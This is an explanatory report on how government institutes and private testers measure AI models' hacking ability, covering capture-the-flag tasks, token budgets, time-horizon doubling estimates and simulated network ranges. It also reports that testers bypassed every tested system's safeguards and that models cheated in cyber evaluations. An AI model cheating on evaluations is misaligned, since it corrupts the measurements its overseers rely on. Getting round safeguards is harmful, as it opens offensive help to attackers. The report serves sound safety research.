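# What government AI institutes and independent testers report about the growth of AI hacking ability

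## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and how the tests work

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can do a hacker's work: find a weakness in a computer system, write code that exploits it, and use that access to reach something valuable. The models tested are large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers connect a model to software that lets it run commands on a computer as well as write text. Developers test their own models this way, government bodies in Britain and the United States test them from outside, and a few private firms do this testing as a business. Defenders can use the same abilities, since a company must find the flaws in its software before it can repair them. A high score therefore suggests that a model could help security teams as well as attackers.

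### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organisation that has tested frontier models, the most capable of their day, since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the trade body techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI reports funding of £66m per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The government told the UK Parliament that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the national technical authority on cyber security.

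AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of results on more than 30 systems without naming the models. The institute also publishes blog posts that report on particular models by name. It withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to avoid giving attackers instructions.

Its American counterpart is much smaller and in some disorder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence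 (CAISSI). Most of its published tests use the name CAISI.

Under the official mandate on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is supposed to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, and assess foreign systems, including searching them for backdoors. The same small office that evaluates the industry is also supposed to defend its interests by guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

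The office has $10m a year to do this, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). One director lasted only days in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. This is consistent with an October Reuters story, which CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Reuters reported that an unnamed White House official had told the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

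The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that is not true of all its work. NIST's news page lists guidance on handling incidents, which already uses the new name, and an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. Earlier entries include joint tests with AISI, papers on the statistics of evaluation, and assessments of models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

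The American centre planned in 2026 to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, with officials from other agencies taking part and some of the work done in classified settings, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, objected that the centre had not said what it would test for. "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them," he wrote. Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

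Irregular is the best-known of the private testers that appear in developers' own accounts. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the Israeli company in 2023, and it works for OpenAI, Anthropic and government clients, as CTech reported in *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Irregular (2025), formerly Pattern Labs, announced that it had raised the $80m in a round led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and put its annual revenue in the millions. Irregular says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that its purpose is to run controlled simulations of how people might misuse frontier models. It publishes descriptions of its methods, and in June 2026 it released its own benchmark. Axios named the security company Wiz and the testing firm Vals AI as builders of similar benchmarks. The Associated Press pointed out that developers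 can limit an outside evaluator's access or drop its services, which gives firms like Irregular a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test.

### One test from start to finish

The most common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The designer hides a short string of text, the flag, where a player can reach it only by exploiting a security weakness, so producing the flag proves, in principle, that the player broke in.

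A tester at AISI starts with access to the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply. Because a language model can only produce text, the tester connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes, and returns the output. The tools can be standard security software. AISI mentioned Wireshark, which captures network traffic, Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks, and Ghidra, which takes compiled programs apart for analysis, in a job advertisement on Tech Nation's site titled *Cyber Security researcher*.

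The target is a self-contained system with a weakness, such as a web application or a program that the model must reverse-engineer, which means working out how it functions from the finished software. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the model reads the output and writes another. Everything the model reads and writes counts against a budget of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AISI's standard budget is 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If the model submits the right flag before the budget runs out, a program records a success.

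Models rarely do the same thing twice, so a single attempt is weak evidence. AISI gave older models 10 attempts at each task, and gave models from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview 5 attempts. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has a success rate of 0.3 on that task, and its score is the mean of its rates over all the tasks. To get the margin of error, AISI divides the standard deviation of the task rates by the square root of the number of tasks (*s*/√*n*). Adding tasks shrinks this margin more reliably than adding attempts at the same tasks. The margin accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set, but not for whether the set resembles a real attack.

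AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to those in AISI's set. Those 16 minutes are the model's time horizon, the measure AISI uses to calculate its doubling times.

Automatic scoring is quick and avoids lenient grading, but a program that checks only the final answer can't detect how the model got it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight after making a serious mistake. Models also cheat, a problem CAISI staff have described from their own experience, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Irregular designs its challenges to block unintended routes, such as stealing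 a password and logging in as an existing user. This isolates the skill being tested but makes the test less realistic, since a real intruder would use the password.

### Narrow tasks, ranges and real software

The challenge above is a narrow cyber task. Such tasks are small and testers can write many of them, so the average scores are precise enough to compare models. But they don't test whether a model can link tasks together. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that an operation against a real target usually takes a chain of different tasks, and the company has built scenarios around such chains.

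A cyber range tests planning and persistence by having a model carry out a whole attack, through many linked steps, on a simulated network. Testers can credit the model for the steps it completed even if it didn't finish the attack. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens on one range, forty times its budget for a narrow task. It had only two ranges when it published its 2026 estimates, too few to draw a trend from. Both simulated small corporate networks with no active defences, and the model started with initial access. Success on them is evidence of what can happen after a break-in at a badly defended organisation, but it is weak evidence about one with a security team on watch, such as a bank. Testers can study evasion separately, as Irregular does with challenges in which the model must work without alerting the monitoring software that companies install on their machines.

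Testers can also try a model on real software. Some tests use flaws that maintainers have already fixed but that were absent from the model's training data. Because the flaws are known, scoring can stay automatic, but the tester has to be sure that the model has never read about them. Other tests have the model look for zero-days, which are flaws the maintainer does not yet know about. A confirmed zero-day is strong evidence because nobody could have leaked the answer. However, testers can't calculate a success rate, since they don't know how many flaws there were to find, and somebody has to check each claim. Even after finding a flaw in a program, a model would need to do more to produce a working attack on an organisation that runs it.

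David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, thinks the whole field is far behind. "We're testing maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities," he told Axios. He has a commercial interest in this criticism because Armadin sells more realistic testing, but AISI accepts much of it and is adding active defences to its ranges.

### AISI's four skill levels

AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them.

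| Level | Experience | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, some technical background | A data analyst or engineer |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | A less-skilled hacker for hire, an opportunistic criminal |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or deep specialism in one area | A ransomware developer, an analyst in a security operations centre |
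| Expert | At least 10 years | A veteran with deep knowledge of both attack and defence |

The label "expert-level" describes the task. A model that solves an expert-level task, which normally takes a veteran, may still fail at something an apprentice finds routine. AISI makes a similar point about its time estimates, noting that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and completes others that people find hard.

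### Why the same model can get different scores

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as rewriting its instructions, adding tools, or changing how the scaffold handles a long job. In two weeks of experiments, AISI staff improved the scaffold for one leading model, which raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the plain one needed.

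A low score may therefore come from a weak model or from too little effort by testers to draw out the model's abilities. AISI accepts that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples), uses less computing power per attempt than it could, and builds a custom scaffold only some of the time. A well-funded attacker may do more to draw out a model's abilities.

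Test results also depend on the version of the model. Developers keep training a model after testers first see it, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. AISI reported in 2026 that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got further in AISI's simulated networks than the one it had previously tested under the same name. A result reported without its checkpoint is therefore slightly ambiguous and may not describe the product customers eventually use.

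Public AI products refuse many hacking requests, and some developers add separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. If these safeguards stay on during a test, a refusal looks the same as a failure in the scores, so the result reflects both what the model can do and what its developer allows. Testing with safeguards disabled measures ability alone, which is closer to what a person could get after defeating the protections. By December 2025 AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some took its experts many hours. Users can easily remove the refusals from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the score without safeguards is the relevant one for those models. Ordinary customers of a closed model will usually get less help than that score suggests. How much access developers give testers to models without safeguards varies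 from test to test.

### One result and a trend

A test result for one model applies to a particular checkpoint, run in a particular scaffold with a fixed budget on a fixed set of tasks. Results over time show how the best available models are improving only if nothing but the models changes. If a tester gave this year's model ten times the tokens and a better scaffold, part of the apparent progress would come from those changes.

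This is why AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap and a simple scaffold for narrow tasks, even though it knows that both lead to underestimates of what current models can do. The underestimate is probably larger for recent models, which benefit more from a bigger budget than older ones do, so the cap may hide some of the most recent growth. The number of attempts has dropped from ten to five, which makes newer scores a little noisier without pushing them up or down.

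The tasks also have to stay the same. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, their scores are too close to tell the models apart. Adding harder tasks makes the differences visible again, but the older models then have to be tested on the new tasks too, which is possible only while someone still offers those models.

A smaller problem is that AISI plots each model at its first release date, even though it tested a later checkpoint of some models from before 2025. Those models' scores are probably too high for their dates, which would make progress since then look slower than it was.

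## The UK institute's estimate of how fast cyber task length doubles

AISI published its first doubling time for cyber tasks in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The best models of late 2023 succeeded on fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks, and the best models two years later succeeded on about half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could solve any expert-level task. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, wrongly describes that task as needing "up to 10 years" of experience, when AISI's expert level starts at ten years.

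The AISI finding that drew most attention was its estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every eight months. In early 2023 models could complete tasks that take a human expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks that take more than an hour. Doubling every eight months would increase task length about thirteenfold over those thirty months, so to pass an hour by mid-2025, models must have started at about five minutes.

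AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter and progress faster. The dating problem described above makes the estimate longer, because AISI plotted some older models at dates too early for the versions it had tested.

Task length has advantages over a success rate. A rise from 9% to 50% depends on which tasks the testers happened to put in the apprentice category, and a success rate can't go above 100%. People outside the field understand minutes of human work. Task length can also, in principle, keep growing as long as somebody writes longer tasks, but AISI ran short of long tasks within months.

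### How working time becomes a doubling time

AISI borrowed its method from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a research non-profit that developed it for software engineering. The method starts with how long a cyber expert would need for each task in AISI's narrow suite. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The eight-month doubling time from 2025 was based on estimates alone.

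The model then attempts every task under the usual token cap, and AISI records its success rate on each one. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, though with plenty of exceptions. To summarise the pattern, the analyst fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time in minutes, the curve is

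ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

where *a* reflects how able the model is and *b* how sharply its success drops each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (*a* − 1.39)/*b*, which is always a shorter time.

If *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.7, values invented for illustration, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, which happens to match AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the same curve, the model has a 12% chance of solving an eight-hour task. A horizon is one point on the curve, so a model with a 16-minute horizon will sometimes solve much longer tasks and sometimes fail at shorter ones.

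A plain logistic fit becomes unreliable when a model solves nearly everything, because the data no longer show where its success rate starts to fall. AISI's more recent work uses a penalised version, which stops the curve from taking extreme values. To show how uncertain each horizon is, AISI recalculates it 1,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, and plots the spread.

In the last step, AISI estimates a single doubling time from the models' horizons. It keeps only the models that were the most capable when released, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line, which is an exponential curve on an ordinary scale. If the line rises by about 0.21 doublings a month, the doubling time is the reciprocal, about 4.7 months. Dropping the weaker models makes sense, since a small, cheap model released in 2026 is little evidence of what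 the best models can do, but it leaves very few points to fit.

If experts guess that every task takes a human twice as long as it really does, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. But if they overestimate long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, the doubling time comes out too short. For example, a true eightfold rise in horizon might look like a sixteenfold one. Four apparent doublings would then really be three, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would really be 6.3 months. This is a concern for AISI, which has only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

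The choice of curve is also open to dispute. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggested in 2025 that a model runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work a task contains. If so, Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Later analysts found curves on which the risk falls as the task goes on, and Ord dropped the hypothesis. Under the range of curves they report for leading models, the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 56 to 106 minutes. The paper argues that even these curves cannot show whether the risk falls within each task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two. This uncertainty is a reason to compare AISI's 80% horizons only with other 80% horizons.

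A horizon measures an amount of human labour, according to a METR (2026) note by one of the original paper's main authors. People often mistake it for the time a model can work alone, but a model might get through an hour's worth of that labour in minutes. The same author thinks many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Why eight months became 4.7

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It published the estimate in May, along with results from two newer models that had already exceeded that trend.

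If the frontier started from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it would reach about 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every eight months, and about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Reaching an eight-hour working day would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and warns that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

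The two estimates don't show that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February, because several things changed between them. The success threshold doesn't explain the difference, since AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. The token budget probably doesn't either, since the scaffold experiments in the 2025 report already used 2.5 million tokens. The remaining possible explanations are the start date, the models released in the meantime, and the human times, which by May included real timings.

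The start date alone could account for most of the change. If the older series ran for 33 months, from early 2023 to October 2025, it contains 4.1 doublings at eight months each. If the last 11 of those months already ran at the faster pace of 4.7 months per doubling, they would supply 2.3 doublings and leave 1.8 for the first 22 months, or roughly one a year. Growth that was slow until late 2024 and fast afterwards would then produce both of AISI's figures without any change of speed over the winter. This calculation is rough, because a fitted line does not simply join its end points, but it shows that the two figures are compatible.

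Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, got different doubling times for cyber tasks when it used different start dates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the group's estimate was 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. The later start date shortened the estimate by 42%, close to the 41% by which AISI's revision shortened its own. The match is partly luck, because the Lyptus series goes back to GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of 30 seconds, while AISI's goes back only to 2023. Still, within one set of results and with one method, changing the start date shifted the estimate by about as much as AISI's revision did.

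AISI's May post gives no figure for the older data refitted from late 2024, which would settle the matter. The institute chose that date because reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, emerged then. That is a sensible place to break the series, but an analyst who picks a break after seeing the curve will tend to find a steeper line after it, and the later start leaves fewer models to fit.

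AISI tested that last weakness by leaving out one model at a time and refitting the line. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the result. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, that range gives a one-year figure of 84 to 122 minutes. The check cannot detect an error that affects all the models together, such as inaccurate human times for the long tasks. AISI ran the check on data from before Claude Mythos Preview.

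### Two models at the end of the scale

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the spring of 2026, and both scored well above the trend lines for eight-month and 4.7-month doubling times. AISI could not say whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Part of the difficulty is that the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the models. Only six were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. When a model passes every task at the top of the scale, the fitted curve has no data showing where its success begins to fall. The results can support a claim that the horizon is long but can hardly set an upper limit on it, which is why the upper error bars for both models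 are so large.

Six tasks are also few enough to overstate a model's ability. If a model could not solve one in five of all the eight-hour hacking tasks that testers might write, a random set of six would include none of those impossible tasks 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The model would then get a perfect score, however many attempts AISI gave it. AISI accepts that a bigger set could turn out harder or easier for models and move the estimates either way.

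Writing longer tasks would help with this, but the trend might still not continue in the same form. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate how a task's difficulty relates to the time it takes people, and finds a roughly linear relationship (on a logarithmic scale of time) over the range that existing tasks cover. The relationship may not stay linear for tasks that take days. If a three-day task is not much harder for a model than a one-day task, time horizons will rise sharply with little change in ability, and if it is much harder, they will stall. The paper also suggests that testers would probably struggle to extend the method past the longest tasks available, which take people about 30 hours.

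### What the token cap and the scaffold do to the trend

The 2.5-million-token cap makes old and new models comparable. AISI also found that without it, success rates were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. But the cap changes the shape of the measured trend.

In a March 2026 post about work with Irregular, AISI wrote that a larger token budget used to make little difference. Many older models plateaued early because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly led to more failure. Newer models make further progress with extra tokens, so a fixed token cap understates recent growth.

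AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from the summer of 2026, reports that models solved around 8% of its narrow tasks only in attempts with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed as many as 50 million. Tasks that take humans longer also take models more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's rule of thumb is that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human an hour, so a 2.5-million cap starts to limit results at about the task length that leading models can now handle. Hacking also suits long attempts because the model can run an exploit and see whether it worked. Extra tokens did not help on a set of health questions, where there is no such check.

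One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released in the year before the post, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI did not convert this into a doubling time. If horizons at the smaller budget still doubled every 4.7 months over that year, a trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months. They would then grow about seventeenfold in a year, compared with sixfold at the smaller budget.

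I would not rely on the exact numbers. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May, so unless the institute had since added longer tasks, the figure is extrapolated. The 2-hour frontier horizon under the cap is also hard to reconcile with the two models that solved almost every task of eight hours or more under the same cap. The post names no models, and the 2 hours may come from the trend line, with individual models well above it. The evidence that raising the cap lengthens the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for how much. Lyptus found the same effect with its own tasks. The Decoder reported that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million.

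The effect of the plain scaffold is less certain. AISI staff achieved the gain of nearly 10 percentage points mentioned earlier by rewriting the model's instructions (partly to include known attack patterns), improving the tool it uses to run commands, and changing how it handles long jobs. They measured the gain on only one model. If a better scaffold lengthened every model's horizon by the same factor, the estimated horizons would all be too low, but the doubling time would still be right.

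If hacking follows the same pattern as software engineering, the plain scaffold understates the ability of models at the start of the 4.7-month series more than those at the end, which makes progress look faster than it was. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the best outside scaffolds' advantage over a basic one peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and had shrunk by AISI's latest tests. AISI couldn't tell whether it shrank because models improved or because the benchmark had run out of hard problems. The cap and the scaffold may therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions, although the evidence for the cap's effect is much better.

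Cheating probably also inflates the measured time horizons somewhat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more often or more skilfully, part of the increase in their horizons comes from cheating rather than from the hacking skill the tasks were meant to test.

### METR's software tasks and other people's cyber tasks

AISI compared its result with METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. Using METR's time horizons at the 80% threshold for frontier models from OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) onwards, it found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. METR had originally reported about seven months over a longer history, so the estimated doubling time for software, like the one for hacking, is much shorter when the start date is later.

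The two series are less independent than they look, because AISI uses METR's method and METR's tasks also include hacking challenges. A flaw in the method would affect both. *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, points out that METR's test had only six tasks of two to four hours when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took it, and that most of these were capture-the-flag contests. The essay suggests that a developer could raise its score by training on such contests. This makes the agreement between 4.7 and 4.2 somewhat less convincing, but it still counts as evidence, because most of METR's tasks are different from AISI's and were written and timed by different people.

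Independent work on cyber tasks began with Sean Peters, who applied METR's method to five public hacking benchmarks, with tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) reported a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. AISI put the same horizon at over an hour at about the same date, more than ten times as long.

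The human times probably explain much of the tenfold gap. Peters had based many of his estimates on times recorded for Cybench, a set of competition challenges. When a reader objected that these were not comparable with other measures of human time, Peters agreed that this might be a significant reason his horizons were so low. In a later note, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he added that he had run each model only once per task. The gap shows that an absolute horizon means little unless readers know whose times the testers used. Growth rates are more reliable, since an error that is the same for every task cancels out.

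Peters first estimated a doubling time of five months, based on about five years of models. He later helped found Lyptus Research, whose study covered 291 tasks and used ten professional security practitioners to ground its estimates of how long the tasks take people. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With better data, the long-run doubling time was much longer than his first estimate, and only the recent figure was close to it.

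| Estimate | Tasks | Models counted from | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Narrow cyber suite, human times all estimated | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months (upper bound) |
| AISI, February 2026 | Narrow cyber suite, over a third of human times measured | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | Mostly software engineering | September 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months (4.0 with Mythos Preview) |
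| Peters, mid-2025 | Five public hacking benchmarks | About 2020 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 291 hacking tasks | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 291 hacking tasks | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

Estimates that treat the period since 2024 separately put the doubling time at 4.0 to 5.7 months. The groups used different tasks, budgets and human times, so the narrow range makes a doubling time of around five months for capped tests fairly credible. Estimates over longer periods disagree more, and they are less useful for predicting what next year's models will do.

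Other results also show AI hacking ability growing, but they don't give a rate. According to AISI, success on the hard tier of Irregular's tests rose from near zero to roughly 60%. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which people with and without technical training had eight hours to solve hacking challenges using chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. They found the harder ones very difficult. RAND reports that users with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. The change comes from the tools as well as the models, because a chatbot gives advice while an agent runs the commands itself.

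### Since May 2026

No post listed on AISI's blog through the end of October 2026 announces a new doubling time for cyber tasks. The summer post on token budgets came closest, but it argued that no single number was enough. AISI now wants testers to report how a model's results change as its budget grows, and it is looking for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. In May, it left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off. That question has not been answered on the same scale, probably because the scale had no hard tasks left.

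AISI's later statements point to a faster trend. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that on 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network. AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to the same report. This judgement rests on harder tests of a different kind, so it cannot be converted into a doubling time in months. AISI also acknowledged that progress in 2026 had exceeded its forecasts, even though it had raised them repeatedly throughout the year, according to Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report.

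## Simulated network attacks: results from The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's narrow tasks had become too easy for the best models by the spring of 2026, but no model had yet finished either of its two cyber ranges. The larger one, The Last Ones, simulates a company's internal network that takes 32 linked steps to take over. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, and a later checkpoint of it finished both ranges in May.

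### The two networks

Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on UK AISI's cyber tests, explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) why the institute decided to build its own ranges. Capture-the-flag challenges usually run on a handful of Linux machines that can all see one another, so a quick scan reveals most of the layout. They contain few false trails, and their designers leave out the slow exploration that fills much of a real attack because players would find it boring. Ghanem thought these dull parts were probably among the obstacles most worth measuring in a model. The ranges already on the market didn't suit AISI either, because most are built to train people and they often steer the player towards a single weakness.

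In 2025 AISI was building its ranges on its own servers from virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers. This let it mix operating systems and put firewalls between parts of a network. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the security company for helping to design and build the ranges. SpecterOps says its scenarios have known completion paths, so there is always a way through, which is not guaranteed on a real network.

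The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of a network. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and first has to find out what is on it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it then has to find weaknesses, steal login details and use them to move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The last milestone is control of the whole network. The weaknesses are ordinary ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, mentions unpatched software, misconfigured systems and reused passwords. The Last Ones therefore tests planning and persistence more than the ability to discover new kinds of flaw.

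Ghanem said the simulations start after the break-in because attackers have many ways to get into a network, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do once it was inside.

It is uncertain how long the attack would take a person. AISI's blog posts give the usual estimate of 20 hours for an expert, but its paper on the ranges estimated 14. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives "over 10 hours" for what appears to be the same range.

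On Cooling Tower, a model has to get through ordinary office-type computers (information technology, or IT) before it can reach the equipment that controls machinery (operational technology, or OT). Cooling Tower has fewer than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but models took longer to solve it, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

### From two steps to sixteen

AISI's paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before with the same number of tokens, so the improvement didn't come from longer attempts.

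Raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens also let models complete up to 59% more steps, without requiring extra skill from the person running the model. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI calculated in a July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that one such attempt cost roughly $85.

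The paper describes the gains as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of steps, just under two for Opus 4.6. The number of tokens needed for each additional step therefore grows rapidly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern in success rates on its narrow tasks. If the pattern continued beyond 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times that budget to average all 32 steps, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars per attempt. It might occasionally finish on a much smaller budget. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a bigger budget was a poor substitute for a better model.

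The best single attempt by any of the seven models reached step 22. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, including about 6 for the first 22 steps. The remaining ten steps would therefore take about 8 hours, or an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes each for the first 22.

On Cooling Tower, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third. The paper still counted this as progress because these models were the first to complete any of the steps reliably.

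An average measures how far models got but not why they stopped. AISI noted in July that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step, or because it can't keep a long plan going. Ghanem had described two ways to investigate. Software can read the logs of hundreds of attempts and summarise where they get stuck, or an expert can sit with the model and give it hints. If a reminder of the overall plan gets the model moving again, it probably had the skill but had lost track of the plan.

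### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 finish the corporate network

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded in 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

The model didn't finish Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the IT sections.

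GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and, like Mythos Preview, got stuck in the IT steps of Cooling Tower. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. But AISI published its GPT-5.5 evaluation on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

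Two other figures for GPT-5.5 have been published. OpenAI's system card, also from April, gave AISI's result as one completion in ten, and AISI's post of 13 May gave three in ten without explaining the change. The versions may have differed, since OpenAI had given the institute both a launch checkpoint and one with fewer refusals. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives the name on AISI's May chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber, which may be the less restricted version that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders. The difference could also be due to chance, since a model that finishes one attempt in five on average will score one, two or three out of ten about 77% of the time.

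In the 30 April evaluation, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at the expert-level narrow tasks, Mythos Preview on 68.6%, GPT-5.4 on 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 48.6%. These percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks, which would mean GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three attempts out of 105. AISI said the gap was within its margin of error. Mythos Preview was ahead in other published figures, with 73% earlier in April against 66.7% (±15.9 points) for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's system card.

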